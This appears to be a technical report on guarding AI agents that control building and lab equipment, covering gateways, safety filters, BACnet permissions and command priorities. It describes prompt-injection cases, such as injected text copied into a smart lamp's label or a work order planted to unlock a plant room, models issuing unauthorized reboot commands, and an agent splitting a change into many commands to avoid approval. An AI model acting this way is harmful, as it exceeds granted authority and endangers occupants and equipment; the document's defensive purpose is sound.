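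The last step is to read the value back. A reply of "accepted" may mean only that the software received the request. On the coating machine, one badly formed command produced no error and no log entry, and the power supply it should have switched on stayed off. In another run the read-back was out of date, so the agent could not see that the machine had failed to start its plasma. At the illustrative site, the gateway reads the setpoint after ten seconds to confirm that the command arrived, and the room temperature after half an hour to check whether the command had the intended effect.

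Before execution, a command must pass every check that applies to it, and a wide margin on one check cannot make up for a failure on another. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule in a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models. A proposed action that fails any of the main checks gets no overall score, even if the diagnosis behind it was right. The framework's rule on authority is also useful for a gateway. Under that rule, poor evidence may reduce a system's authority, but a model-generated claim that more is needed cannot increase it.

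### The smart-lamp experiment

Yang tested how much the simpler checks achieve on a smart lamp with three functions, which were to set the brightness, set a text label, and reboot. Yang gave 60 adversarial prompts to five models from four vendors, three times each, and collected 675 commands, then ran these commands through several checkers. One was the gateway of the Device Context Protocol. Another used the plain Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools, and a third used a well-written interface description in OpenAPI, a standard format for web services. A command counted as refused if the checker stopped it before it reached the device.

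The results were clearest for permissions. The models issued 138 reboot commands that the session had no permission to give. The Device Context Protocol and OpenAPI blocked all 138, while plain MCP let every one through. Software that checks permissions against a list should block every such command, so the more informative finding is how readily the models issued them.

Prompt injection produced 160 commands. In seven of them, the model followed the injected text and tried to reboot the lamp, and the permission check blocked all seven. In the other 153, the model copied the injected text into the lamp's label. Limits on the label's length and permitted characters blocked 118 of these. In total, the protocol blocked 125 of the 160 commands (78%), compared with 1% for plain MCP. The 35 that got through did little harm on a lamp, but in a building another agent might later read the injected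 text in such a label.

The 78% figure probably overstates the protocol's effectiveness, because Yang wrote some of its checks with these attacks in mind. In the first run, the protocol had no limits on text and refused only 30% of the injected commands, so Yang added the limits and ran the same commands again.

Range and unit checks rejected only 11% of the commands in the out-of-range category and 6% in the unit category, because the models had usually corrected the number already. When asked for a brightness of 200, for example, they mostly sent 100. The checker had no way to determine whether the person wanted 100.

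OpenAPI blocked the same share of commands as the new protocol in both the permission and injection tests. An operator therefore needs only an interface description that states the limits and software that applies them, not this particular protocol. Yang measured about 15.6 milliseconds for a command and its reply with or without the checks, so speed is no obstacle. The evidence is still narrow because it comes from a single author who designed the protocol, the device was a toy, and the five models tested did not include the leading closed models of the time. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) treats checks of this kind as the lowest of four layers, with hardware interlocks, operator approval and facility policy above them.

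### Limits inside the control software

The coating machine that Penkov and colleagues used is a more demanding case. It is a sputtering system, which deposits layers about a nanometre thick in a vacuum chamber, here to make mirrors for X-rays. The agent wrote recipes for the machine and submitted them to its control software, which limited the agent by five mechanisms:

1. A licence setting determines whether the agent server starts at all.
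2. Each agent's key carries one of three levels of access: read, run recipes, or command devices directly.
3. Site-wide ceilings can lower the level of every key.
4. The server checks each incoming command against the key's level again.
5. Interlocks stop the agent's commands on the same path that serves the operator panels.

None of the five mechanisms depends on the agent's cooperation. Penkov and colleagues describe the agent's capability as bounded "by construction rather than by instruction". The fifth mechanism has a practical advantage, because technicians who have tested an interlock from the panel have also tested it for the agent. During the study, the agent's key allowed recipes but no direct device commands, which was enough for it to do the job. After two corrections based on measurements, its mirror came within 0.8% of the target layer spacing.

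Nobody tried to break these protections, and the researchers do not claim that they would withstand an attack. They compare their system with a trapped-ion laboratory whose team ran 1,932 attack scripts against its own filter and found that attacks could evade one stage. The paper discloses that Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, so an independent test would be especially valuable.

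Access levels restrict which commands an agent may give, but not their order. A finite state machine can restrict the order by listing the states equipment can be in and the permitted moves between them. For an air-handling unit, the states might be off, fan running, and cooling, with no direct move from off to cooling. An agent's plan is then a sequence of moves, and software can check the whole sequence before the first step.

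Vyas and Mercangöz tested this arrangement on 180 randomly generated state machines with 4 to 25 states. A model had to plan a path from a fault to normal operation, and a checker followed the plan and sent any error back to the model, which could revise the plan up to five times. GPT-4o's first plan was valid in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the machine. With the corrections, GPT-4o and its smaller version found a valid path every time. A small Llama model found one for only 30% of the largest machines.

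In the general design, control passes to a cautious fallback or a person when the attempts to correct a plan run out. The experiment instead kept the last plan even if it was invalid, which would be unacceptable in a real plant. Its states were also abstract numbers, and the study's only physical equipment was a pair of small laboratory heaters. The results show that checking and correcting plans works when the list of permitted moves is right, but they don't show how hard it is to write such a list for a building.

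### Checks that use a model of the equipment

Fixed ranges work poorly when the safe value depends on what the equipment will do next. A gateway can instead predict a command's effect and check whether the result would be safe. The prediction should come from a conventional physical model rather than a language model. When Vyas and Mercangöz had a language model forecast a heater's temperature, the forecast was 3.3 °C too high after 30 seconds.

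The Simplex design is the older of two common ways to use such predictions. Engineers devised it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, it has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that people do trust, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Misra and colleagues point out that a later version works even when the internals of the untrusted controller are unavailable, as they are with a commercial language model. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the monitor's rule, which in simplified form reads:

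- If the predicted next state under the requested command is in the safe set, send the requested command.
- Otherwise, send the trusted controller's command.

Defining the safe set is the difficult part. It should contain only states from which the trusted controller can still recover, so it must exclude some states in which no damage has occurred yet. In the server-room example, the standby unit takes 15 minutes to start, and warming at 0.5 °C a minute would add 7.5 °C in that time. To keep the room below the servers' 35 °C shutdown point, the trusted controller therefore has to start the unit before the room passes 27.5 °C. A monitor that waited until 34 °C would act too late to prevent a shutdown. If the monitor checks once a minute, the room could warm by another 0.5 °C between checks, which lowers the limit to 27 °C.

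A cautious estimate makes the system safer but restricts the agent. If the team assumed warming of 0.8 °C a minute, the recovery limit would fall from 27.5 to 23 °C, and the agent could hardly change anything. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this restriction as the main drawback of Simplex, because the untrusted controller can operate only in the region from which the trusted controller has been shown to recover. The paper proposes keeping several trusted controllers and choosing between them according to the situation, and tests this on a small robot following a path.

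The second method, a barrier condition, slows the equipment down as it approaches a limit. Let *h* be the remaining margin:

*h* = *T*max − *T*

The gateway then requires that each step use up no more than a fraction *g* of that margin:

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *g*) × *h*(now)

With *T*max at 27 °C and *g* at 0.25, a server room at 25 °C has a margin of 2 °C. After the next step the margin must be at least 1.5 °C, so the temperature may not exceed 25.5 °C. It may reach about 25.9 °C after the second step and about 26.2 °C after the third, so the room can keep approaching 27 °C, but ever more slowly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the fraction as a tuning parameter. At 1, the filter allows any step that stays within the limit, and near 0 it intervenes early. The effect also depends on the length of the step. A fraction of 0.25 lets the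 margin shrink by up to 25% in a minute if applied every minute, but by up to 82% if applied every ten seconds.

A barrier filter usually adjusts a command instead of replacing it. As Du and Chan describe, it finds the closest command to the requested one that still meets the condition. If the agent asks for 20% cooling and the model predicts 25.8 °C, the filter might send 40%, which keeps the room at 25.5 °C. Refusal was better in the meeting-room case, where the number itself was probably a misunderstanding. When the filter changes a command, the gateway should tell the agent which value it sent, or the agent will plan its next step as if its original command had been used.

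The barrier condition is useful only if some available command can satisfy it. If the cooling has failed, even a 100% cooling command will not stop the room from warming, and the filter has no safe command to choose. The two methods therefore work well together, with the barrier condition used in normal operation and the trusted controller used when no adjustment is enough. According to the 2026 paper on regions of attraction, barrier filters can also chatter, switching rapidly between values, which wears out valves and dampers.

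### What the checks miss

All of these checks rely on measurements. Suppose the server-room limit is 27 °C, and a thermometer beside a cold-air outlet reads 25 °C while the air entering the servers is at 28 °C. The gateway calculates a margin of 2 °C and permits more warming, although the air entering the servers is already 1 °C over the limit. Read-back does not help if it uses the same thermometer. A second sensor on separate wiring would help, provided the gateway stops the agent's changes when the two sensors disagree. Misra and colleagues count holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions when evidence is poor, and a gateway should let an agent do any of them.

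Wrong labels have the same effect as wrong readings. Penkov and colleagues found that their machine's configuration had the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. The simulator used the same file, so every earlier recipe had looked right in simulation but would have been wrong on the machine. No check could have caught the error, because each one compared the recipe with the mistaken configuration. One of them noticed the swap before the first real run. In a building, someone should command each point once and watch which equipment moves.

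A poor model of the equipment can be as harmful. If the team assumed that the server room warms at 0.5 °C a minute but it actually warms at 0.8 °C, a handover at 27.5 °C leaves about nine minutes before the servers shut down, and the standby unit needs 15. On the coating machine, a recipe passed validation without warnings but produced layers 20% too thick, because carbon was building up 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. The machine also completed a run with an empty holder because it had no sensor to detect this. Measurements outside the safety system revealed both problems.

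Predictions can also cover too short a period. If a chilled-water valve is forced open, a one-minute forecast will not show the condensation that forms overnight. Misra and colleagues set the forecast length in the plant's profile or the evaluator's settings, so that the system under evaluation cannot shorten it and leave out delayed harm.

Finally, commands that are harmless individually can do damage together. An agent at the illustrative site may change one office's setpoint without approval but must ask before changing all 120 zones. If the gateway only checks each command separately, the agent can change every zone by sending 120 commands, even without intending to evade the rule. The gateway therefore has to count how many zones the agent has changed. After ten zones in an hour, for instance, it could treat further changes as part of a building-wide change and require approval.

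The ban on stopping the workshop's supply fan while the fume extraction runs can fail if two agents send "stop the fan" and "start the extraction" in the same second. If the gateway checks both commands against the current state, both pass, because neither has taken effect yet. The gateway should handle commands to linked equipment one at a time and wait for the read-back from the first before it checks the second.

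This works only if both commands pass through the same gateway. If the ventilation and the workshop equipment have separate gateways, each can enforce its own limits correctly and still allow the combination. According to *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), the same difficulty arises when every agent has its own safety mechanism, so someone still has to analyse how the separately controlled parts affect one another. For the fan and the extraction, the simplest solution is a hard-wired interlock between the two machines, which works whichever gateway the commands come through.

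## Giving agents identities and permissions

Much building and factory equipment carries out any valid command without checking who sent it, so a command that bypasses the gateway may still take effect. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), most operational technology networks run without authentication, so they cannot verify who sent a command. They therefore cannot reliably determine whether the sender is authorized to give it.

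BACnet is the most common building protocol. BACnet International's *BACnet Protocol Expands Dominant Market Share in Latest Market Research Report* puts its share at 77% of projects worldwide, up from 64% in 2018. In *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure*, Verush (2026) describes a teaching rack at a Swiss hackathon, where a room controller accepted a new brightness value from a test program on the network. The lights may not have changed, because a higher-ranked command was in force at the time. An AI agent's computer on an unprotected BACnet network is in the same position as that test program, though Verush makes no claim about other installations.

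False commands can do serious harm even when no AI agent is involved. In January 2024, an attack on a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather, according to the security company Dragos.

### BACnet's move from equal authority to permissions

BACnet Secure Connect, a newer version of the protocol, encrypts messages and admits only devices that hold a certificate, a signed file that proves the device belongs to the site. But ASHRAE (2024), the engineering society that maintains BACnet, acknowledges that all admitted devices have equal authority. At the illustrative site, a meeting-room controller with a valid certificate could command an air-handling unit as freely as the operator's workstation.

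ASHRAE's Addendum 135-2020cp, approved in November 2024, lets devices distinguish between their peers. Anyone can read public data, such as a room temperature, but other operations require a permission. Four of the nine standard permissions matter most for agents. "Adjust" covers setpoints, "control" covers ordinary operating commands, "override" covers commands that displace normal control, and "config" covers programming. An agent with only the "adjust" permission can change a setpoint but cannot force a valve open or rewrite a control program.

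A device can prove that it has a permission by sending a signed access token with its command. Suppose a contractor has replaced the chilled-water valve on air-handling unit 2 and needs to open and close it from a laptop:

1. The laptop sends the command. The unit's controller has no policy for this laptop, so it refuses and names the missing permission, "override".
2. The laptop asks an authorization server for a token that covers this controller and this permission.
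3. The server finds the facilities team's policy for the job and returns a token, signed so that nobody can alter it.
4. The laptop repeats the command with the token attached.
5. The controller checks the signature, the dates, and whether the token names this controller and this laptop. It also checks where on the network the command came from and whether the permission covers it. Then it moves the valve.

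A thief who copied the token could not use it from another device, because the controller compares the name in the token with the sender's certified identity.

The other route is to store the policy in the controller beforehand. The policy holds the same kind of information as a token, and the controller looks it up when a command arrives. This suits permanent connections and older Secure Connect devices that cannot send tokens, but it takes more upkeep. At the illustrative site, giving one new device access to all 124 controllers means adding 124 entries, and withdrawing access means deleting them all, whereas with tokens the team changes one policy on the server. If a command arrives with an invalid token, the controller refuses it even if a stored policy would have allowed it.

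ASHRAE illustrates the benefit with a compromised zone controller. The controller cannot impersonate the workstation to write to other equipment, because it cannot change the identity in its certificate. It can still send false readings to its air-handling unit, which might then cool rooms that are already cold.

The protection depends on the devices between the sender and the controller. Secure Connect messages usually pass through a hub, which decrypts them, so a compromised hub could alter or invent a command. A policy can require a direct connection for critical commands. Older hubs and routers cannot authenticate a sender, and newer equipment removes the sender's identity from messages relayed by these older devices. The command may still arrive, but the controller can no longer verify who sent it.

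The addendum leaves two gaps for AI agents. Its standard permissions don't include value ranges, so "adjust" allows a setpoint of 5 °C as well as 22 °C. It also assigns identities to devices, so if three agents and an operator all send commands through the BMS, the zone controllers identify the BMS as the sender of every command. The gateway therefore still has to tell the agents apart and apply each agent's limits.

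### How far products have adopted it

Few products seem to have these features yet. The addendum became revision 29 of the protocol (ASHRAE SSPC 135, *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published*, 2024). In July 2026, BACnet Testing Laboratories' *Testing Policies* (2026) still listed no test plan for any revision after 26. Products newly certified in 2026 need only meet revision 18, which dates from 2016, and products already certified need not update when the minimum rises.

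Each January, the minimum becomes the highest revision that has had a test plan for at least four years. Revision 29 cannot become the minimum before January 2031, even if the laboratories publish its test plan before the end of 2026. A manufacturer can submit a newer product earlier under interim tests, but BACnet Testing Laboratories' *Interim Test Specification* (2024) contained none when it came out that December.

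Suppliers' documents support this. Chipkin's *BACnet AuthRequest Service*, from a company that sells BACnet software, puts authorization on the company's roadmap and notes that most devices neither grant nor request tokens. Cimetrics' *BACnet Protocol Implementation Conformance Statement* (2025), for a software kit that other developers build on, claims conformance to revision 24 of the protocol. These documents don't provide a count of products, and some manufacturer may be further ahead. A buyer can check a product by asking for its conformance statement, which Chipkin's *What B-AS Is* recommends for verifying claims.

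CISA finds that sites often disable the secure versions of OT protocols, including Secure Connect, to make integration easier or to keep older devices working. For equipment that cannot use the secure versions, CISA recommends sending the old protocol through an encrypted, authenticated tunnel that ends just outside the device. At most sites, the gateway and the network around it will therefore have to enforce agents' permissions for some years.

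### Roles at the illustrative site

A role is a named set of permissions. The table gives six for the illustrative site, three for agents and three for people.

| Role | Permitted points | Values | Hours | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort agent | Cooling setpoints in office zones | 20–26 °C | 06:00–20:00, working days | 90 days |
| Energy agent | Supply-air and chilled-water temperature setpoints; submeters, read only | Supply air 13–16 °C; chilled water 6–8 °C | Any | 90 days |
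| Robot dispatcher (agent) | Errands for the six robots | Approved routes; loads within the robot's outline | 07:00–19:00, working days | 90 days |
| Facilities operator | Heating, cooling and ventilation points, except safety functions | Limits of the equipment | On shift | Yearly review, or on leaving the job |
| Security officer | The 60 doors | Lock or unlock | On shift | Yearly review, or on leaving the job |
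| Maintenance contractor | Chilled-water valve and fan of air-handling unit 2 | Valve 0–100% open; fan on or off | Tuesday, 08:00–16:00 | End of the visit |

An agent can do only what its role permits, so the comfort agent has no access to the server room. A permitted command must still pass the gateway's other checks, and whether a person must approve it depends on its command class. For example, the energy agent is allowed to send a new supply-air setpoint at three in the morning, but the gateway reports the change and refuses a step that is too large.

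The agents' roles expire after 90 days so that someone has to review them. By then the building may have new tenants, or the provider may have updated the model behind the agent. No agent can edit the table or extend its own role.

### Three ways to decide one case

The contractor's valve test illustrates how the main ways of assigning permissions differ. In role-based control, the facilities team gives the contractor a role that carries a set of rights. This is easy to understand and audit, but a general role such as "air-handling contractor" would give access to all four units for as long as the contractor held it, while the job needs only one unit for eight hours. Separate roles for each unit and working day would fit better, but the team would need 20 of them, and somebody would still have to remove the contractor from the role on Tuesday evening.

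Attribute-based control allows or refuses each command based on the facts at that moment. A rule might allow the valve test if an approved work order names the contractor and the unit, and the current time is within the order's hours. On Wednesday the same rule blocks the command without anyone having to act. However, anyone who can change those facts can also change the permission. If an agent can both file work orders and mark them approved, it can give a contractor access that no person has agreed to. The gateway should therefore take the approval from a field that only an authorised person can set.

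In capability-based control, a contractor might receive a token that carries the right to move a particular valve until four o'clock. In the pure form of this scheme, anyone who holds the token can use it. This lets a colleague take over the job, but it also gives access to anyone who copies the token. BACnet tokens also list rights, but each works only when used by the device it names, so a colleague with a different laptop would need a new token. ASHRAE considers tokens especially useful for technicians and others who need temporary access.

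A site can combine these methods. At the illustrative site, roles suit staff and permanently installed agents, attributes can narrow those roles by time or equipment state, and tokens suit visits. Where old devices cannot support such detailed permissions, CISA accepts coarse roles as one of several layers of protection, alongside network separation and monitoring.

### When an agent acts for someone with fewer rights

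Roles are not enough when an agent takes requests from other people, because they can use the agent's rights to do things they may not do themselves. Suppose a tenant at the illustrative site rents ten zones on the third floor and may set them between 21 and 25 °C. The tenant asks the comfort agent to set a fifth-floor meeting room, rented by another company, to 20 °C. The gateway lets the command through because the agent may change that room and 20 °C is within the agent's permitted range, even though the tenant may not make that change.

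Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to allow only what both parties may do:

permitted = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

The gateway refuses the request for the fifth-floor room because there is no overlap. The overlap for the tenant's own ten zones is 21 to 25 °C, which is narrower than the agent's usual range.

The gateway must get the requester's identity from the system where the tenant logged in, not from the agent, which may have misread the message or accepted a false signature in it. Agents must also include that identity when they pass on a request. If the comfort agent passes a tenant's request to the energy agent, and the energy agent treats it as the comfort agent's own, the limits on the tenant's permissions no longer apply.

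Prompt injection is partly a permissions problem. A work order might contain an instruction to give the contractor access to all four air-handling units and unlock the plant room. Whether someone wrote the instruction in good faith or an outsider planted it, nobody with authority over those units or doors has approved it. Messages and work orders may influence which permitted commands an agent chooses, but they must never add to the commands it is permitted to use.

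Developers can also train models to resist such text, or filter it out before the agent reads it. Both make successful injections rarer, but an operator cannot predict which message will get through. A permission check can block an action without identifying the message that prompted it, which is why it stopped every injected reboot of Yang's smart lamp. The team should therefore set an agent's role on the assumption that it will eventually obey the most harmful instructions it reads.

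Permissions do not prevent an agent from causing harm within its permitted range. An attacker could still plant a message that makes the comfort agent set offices to 26 °C on a hot day. The limit on how many zones the agent may change in an hour limits the harm to a nuisance.

The overlap rule can also block useful requests. A cleaner who reports that a fifth-floor office is freezing has no right to change its temperature, so under the rule the agent could do nothing. One solution is for the agent to treat the message as a reason to check the room's thermometer. If it reads 17 °C, the agent may bring the room back to its normal setpoint under its own role, because the reading would justify that change without the message. If it reads 22 °C, the agent passes the report to the facilities operator.

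Controllers can also become confused deputies. A BACnet controller can hold references to points on other devices, and it reads or writes those points with its own credentials. Anyone who can edit the references can therefore use the controller's access. ASHRAE defines a separate permission, "bind", for editing these references, and no agent at the illustrative site should have it.

### Logging commands and withdrawing access

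Each agent needs its own identity. If all three agents shared one BMS account, the log would show that the account changed a setpoint but not which agent did it, and disabling the account would stop all three. CISA acknowledges that people in control rooms often share accounts, and recommends extra controls for those accounts until newer equipment can support separate ones. Agents are new to the site, so there is no existing practice of sharing accounts to accommodate.

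For every command, the gateway should record the agent, the person it acted for, the requested value, the decision and the model version. CISA recommends sending session logs out of the OT network to a store with no path back, so that someone who breaks into the store can't reach the equipment from there. Newer BACnet devices can also list recent refusals, but each manufacturer chooses which events to keep, so the gateway needs its own complete log.

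When a BACnet authorization server denies a request or grants less than the client asked for, ASHRAE requires it to notify a person or a management system. A request from the comfort agent for "config" permission suggests that someone has set the agent up wrongly or that it is following text it should have ignored. Staff should find out why the agent asked rather than grant the permission to stop the alerts, even if the agent keeps repeating the request.

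Withdrawing an agent's access should take one step. At the illustrative site, the operator disables the agent's identity at the gateway, which then rejects every new command from the agent. Setpoints the agent has already written remain until something releases them.

Tokens are harder to withdraw. A controller can verify a token without contacting the server, so the system keeps working when the server is down, but the controller may miss a cancellation. ASHRAE makes both the check for cancelled tokens and the expiry date optional. A token with no expiry could work until someone replaces the key that controllers use to verify it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. The simplest safeguard is a short token life. If tokens last 15 minutes, a device can keep operating for at most 15 minutes after its access is withdrawn, provided the controller's clock is right.

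If the authorization server fails, every device that depends on short-lived tokens loses access within 15 minutes. This is acceptable for an agent, since the local controllers keep running without it, but not for an operator dealing with a burst pipe. Operators therefore need stored policies or an emergency account, which CISA treats as essential and wants closely audited.

Security measures can lock out legitimate users. Secure Connect devices refuse a connection when a certificate has expired, so one missed renewal can cut a controller off from the BMS. The trade publication Dark Reading reported that a 2021 attack in Germany cut an engineering firm off from hundreds of devices it had installed in an office building, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers. The attackers had used the system's own security key to lock about three-quarters of the building's devices,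 and staff had to work the lights from the circuit breakers. A site should hold its own keys offline and know how to run the building without them.

### Separating the networks

Separating networks limits what a misled agent, or an intruder with a stolen password, can reach. The illustrative site has three networks: an office network for email, tenants' messages and work orders; a middle network for the agents and the gateway; and an equipment network for the BMS and its controllers. A firewall between the middle and equipment networks allows commands only from the gateway. An agent that uses a cloud model also needs an internet connection, which is a further reason to keep its computer off the equipment network.

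The IT and OT networks should not share accounts. CISA advises against connecting their identity systems directly, because attackers can use stolen office credentials to move into OT if the two share accounts. At the illustrative site, the facilities operator has one password for email and another for the BMS. Remote contractors connect through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entrance. It checks a second proof of identity and can record the session.

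Some agents do not need to send anything to the control system. An agent that only looks for wasted energy can work from a copy of the meter readings, which the site sends out through a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. The agent cannot send a command back, even if it reaches a wrong conclusion or someone tricks it into trying. A person reads its advice and decides what to do, so bad advice can cause harm only if someone with the authority to act on it does so. The comfort agent has to write setpoints, so it needs a connection into the control system, which the site should restrict as tightly as it can.

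CISA published its guide on 29 April 2026 with four US government departments and agencies, including the Department of Energy and the FBI. The guide applies "zero trust", in which defenders trust no device merely because it is inside the network and assume that an intruder is already there. It rejects applying office security methods wholesale to OT, where a blocked command or a badly timed update can stop a physical process. It gives verifying a message's origin and integrity priority over keeping the message secret, and it recommends that each part of the network be able to run without the others. Controllers that keep the building running when the middle network is down already meet that recommendation.

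CISA also warns that ordinary mistakes can break this separation, such as misconfiguring a virtual network or writing a firewall rule that allows too much. A network diagram is therefore weak evidence that the networks are separate. After every change, the facilities team should try to send a harmless command from an agent's computer directly to a zone controller and confirm that it does not arrive.

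## Settling conflicts between agents, schedules and people

Permissions determine who may change a point, but several permitted senders can give it different values. At the illustrative site, a schedule, an agent and an operator could all command the same damper in one day, and a fire would require another position. Building engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, and BACnet includes a method to resolve it.

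### The priority array

A BACnet point that supports ranking can hold up to 16 values in a list called the priority array. Level 1 ranks highest and level 16 lowest. Each command specifies a level, the controller stores the value there, and the highest-ranked value controls the equipment. To release a command, the sender writes an empty value at the same level, and the next value in rank applies. If all 16 entries are empty, the controller uses a default stored with the point.

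*Command prioritization*, by the automation equipment manufacturer Beckhoff, gives the standard meanings of the priority levels. Level 1 is for manual life safety, 2 for automatic life safety, 5 for critical equipment control such as defrosting, 6 for minimum on and off times, and 8 for a manual operator. Each site can assign the other levels, and a command sent without a level goes to 16.

Suppose the facilities team adds the outdoor-air damper on air-handling unit 1 to the energy agent's role. Schedules write at level 15 and the energy agent at level 13. The default position is 10% open.

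| Step | Event | Level 2 | Level 8 | Level 13 | Level 15 | Damper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:00: the schedule opens the damper for the working day | – | – | – | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 10:00: the agent brings in cool outdoor air to save chilled water | – | – | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 11:00: the operator nearly closes the damper because a lorry is idling by the intake | – | 20% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
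| 4 | 11:20: smoke control shuts the damper | 0% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 | All four release in turn, highest rank first | – | – | – | – | 20%, 60%, 30%, then 10% |

During steps 3 and 4, the agent's value stays in the array but has no effect. An agent that doesn't account for ranks may treat the damper as broken and keep resending the command. The gateway should therefore report both the damper's position and the level in force.

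The release in step 5 can also restore an outdated command. Suppose the operator forgets about the lorry and releases the damper at 15:00. It opens to 60%, which the agent chose at 10:00, when the outdoor air was at 16 °C. If the air has since reached 30 °C, the unit draws in hot air that the chillers have to cool. An agent should therefore keep reviewing its value while a higher-ranked command overrides it, and withdraw it once the reason for it no longer applies.

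The point's time stamp won't show that the value is old, because a correction to the standard (ASHRAE, 2020) specifies that after a release the "last command time" is the time of the release, here 15:00. Points that support the feature also keep a separate list of when each level was last written, and the gateway should read that list.

### What the array does not settle

Some points have no priority ranking for commands. According to Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, output points, such as a valve position, always have a priority array, but the manufacturer decides whether to include one for value points. Setpoints are usually value points, so the commands agents send most often are the least certain to be ranked. Without an array, each write replaces the previous value. EnOcean, which supplies building-automation equipment, notes that devices using the older Modbus and LON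 protocols always behave this way.

If an operator sets such a point to 21 °C and an agent writes 24 °C five minutes later, the agent's value overwrites the operator's. Novant's *Point Writes* describes a partial remedy, in which the company's platform keeps 16 levels in its own memory for every point and sends only the winning value to the device. This works for commands that pass through the platform, but an operator at a BMS screen may bypass it. The gateway should therefore read the point before each agent's write. If the value differs from the last one the gateway sent, someone else has changed it, and the agent should leave the point alone for a few hours.

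A high rank also doesn't mean that the sender was entitled to use it. If nothing checks authorization, an agent can write at level 1 and reopen a damper that smoke control has shut. BACnet can record the source of each value in the array, and ASHRAE (2024) clarified how those records work, but they only help someone investigate afterwards. Some products restrict ranks. In Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*, a user's privileges determine which levels the user can command or release. VOLTTRON's *BACnet Driver*, part of an open-source platform for building-control programs, returns an error if a program tries to write above a set level. The default limit is level 8, so a program can still write at the operator's own level.

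Default settings can accidentally give an agent the same priority level as a human operator. OPC Foundation's *Write with priority* covers software that translates between BACnet and OPC UA, a protocol common in factories, and recommends level 8 as the default for writes. An agent connected this way would share the operator's level, and the most recent write from either would take effect. In Schneider Electric's building software, an ordinary write goes to level 16, but a "forced" value goes to level 8. Before connecting an agent, the team should send a test command and check which level it arrives at.

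### Levels for agents

The illustrative site assigns its levels as follows:

| Level | Sender |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Fire and smoke control |
| 5–6 | Equipment protection in the local controllers |
| 8 | Facilities operator and contractors |
| 12 | Comfort agent |
| 13 | Energy agent |
| 15 | Schedules |
| 16 | Nobody |

Agents rank below level 8 so that an operator can overrule them from any screen, without first finding out which agent is responsible. They rank above the schedules because their commands would otherwise do nothing during working hours. The drawback is that a value left by a crashed agent overrides the schedule until something releases it.

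Each agent has its own level because two senders at the same level overwrite each other, and when either one releases the point, it also removes the other's value. The comfort agent ranks higher because, if the team lets both agents control the same point, an unnecessary expense is easier to accept than an overheated office. Level 16 stays empty so that any value there shows that a product has not been set up properly.

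These numbers will not suit every building. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) puts scheduling at 15, as the illustrative site does, but Novant's convention puts it at 10, where schedules would outrank both agents. The University of Sydney's *BMCS Standard* keeps levels 3 and 4 available for an enterprise platform that may need high-priority access. That could make sense for a campus-wide emergency, but an agent running on the platform must not inherit those levels, because an operator writing at level 8 could not overrule it.

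Operators also need to see which priority level is controlling a point. The University of Calgary requires BMS graphics to show this for every point that people can command. Without that display, operators may have to search for the level. The Schneider support article *How to view the current Priority level controlling an Analog BACnet object* (2018) covers a point that a third party was holding at an unknown level, and offers a short program that checks all 16 levels.

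### Reserving equipment in advance

The array compares commands at a single moment, but some jobs require exclusive use of equipment for longer, such as an hour-long test of how quickly a floor warms up when its cooling is reduced. VOLTTRON's *Actuator Agent* manages equipment reservations for these jobs. It is ordinary software, but VOLTTRON calls every program on its platform an agent, whether or not it uses an AI model.

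A program requests a "task", which lists one or more devices and a time slot for each. Two tasks conflict if their slots on the same device overlap, though one may start at the moment another ends. If the Actuator Agent turns a request down, it reports which tasks are in the way and when they run, so the program can choose another time. Every task has one of three priorities:

| Priority | Can it displace other tasks? | Can a HIGH task displace it? |
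|---|---|---|
| HIGH | Yes, those that allow it | No |
| LOW | No | Only before its first slot starts |
| LOW_PREEMPT | No | At any time, with 60 seconds' grace if a slot is open |

The grace period gives the displaced program time to put the equipment back in order, for example by restoring a supply-air setpoint. Smoke control cannot wait 60 seconds, so it needs another way to control the damper.

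In this system, the requesting program sets its own priority, so an AI agent could mark every task HIGH. Two HIGH tasks cannot displace each other, so whichever agent books first keeps the equipment. At the illustrative site, the gateway would instead set the priority according to the agent's role and reserve HIGH for tasks an operator has approved.

The default settings also allow any program to write to a device that nobody has reserved. This is convenient for small adjustments, but an agent that never makes reservations can change a device's settings an hour before someone else's test and spoil the starting conditions. The team can require a reservation for every write by changing one setting, allow_no_lock_write.

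Reservations apply only to programs that go through VOLTTRON. An operator at the BMS can still override a reservation, because VOLTTRON writes to BACnet at priority level 16, the lowest, by default. At the illustrative site, that default would also give the agent lower priority than the schedule, so the team would have to set the level to 12 or 13.

### When two agents keep correcting each other

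Neither method prevents a conflict between agents that write to different points. Consider ten sunny offices on air-handling unit 1. The comfort agent sets their temperatures, and the energy agent sets the temperature of the air that the unit supplies. Cooling is proportional to airflow multiplied by the difference between room and supply-air temperature. At first each office holds 23 °C with 13 °C air at 80% of its maximum airflow:

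0.8 × (23 − 13) = 8

If the heat entering the offices stays constant, this product must stay at 8, so an office at full airflow settles 8 °C above the supply air unless its setpoint is higher.

| Step | Event | Supply air | Setpoint | Airflow | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 13 °C | 23 °C | 80% | 23 °C |
| 2 | The energy agent detects spare airflow and warms the supply air to save chiller electricity | 16 °C | 23 °C | 100% | 24 °C |
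| 3 | Occupants complain of heat, and the comfort agent lowers the setpoint | 16 °C | 21 °C | 100% | 24 °C |
| 4 | The energy agent detects fully open dampers and cools the supply air again | 13 °C | 21 °C | 100% | 21 °C |
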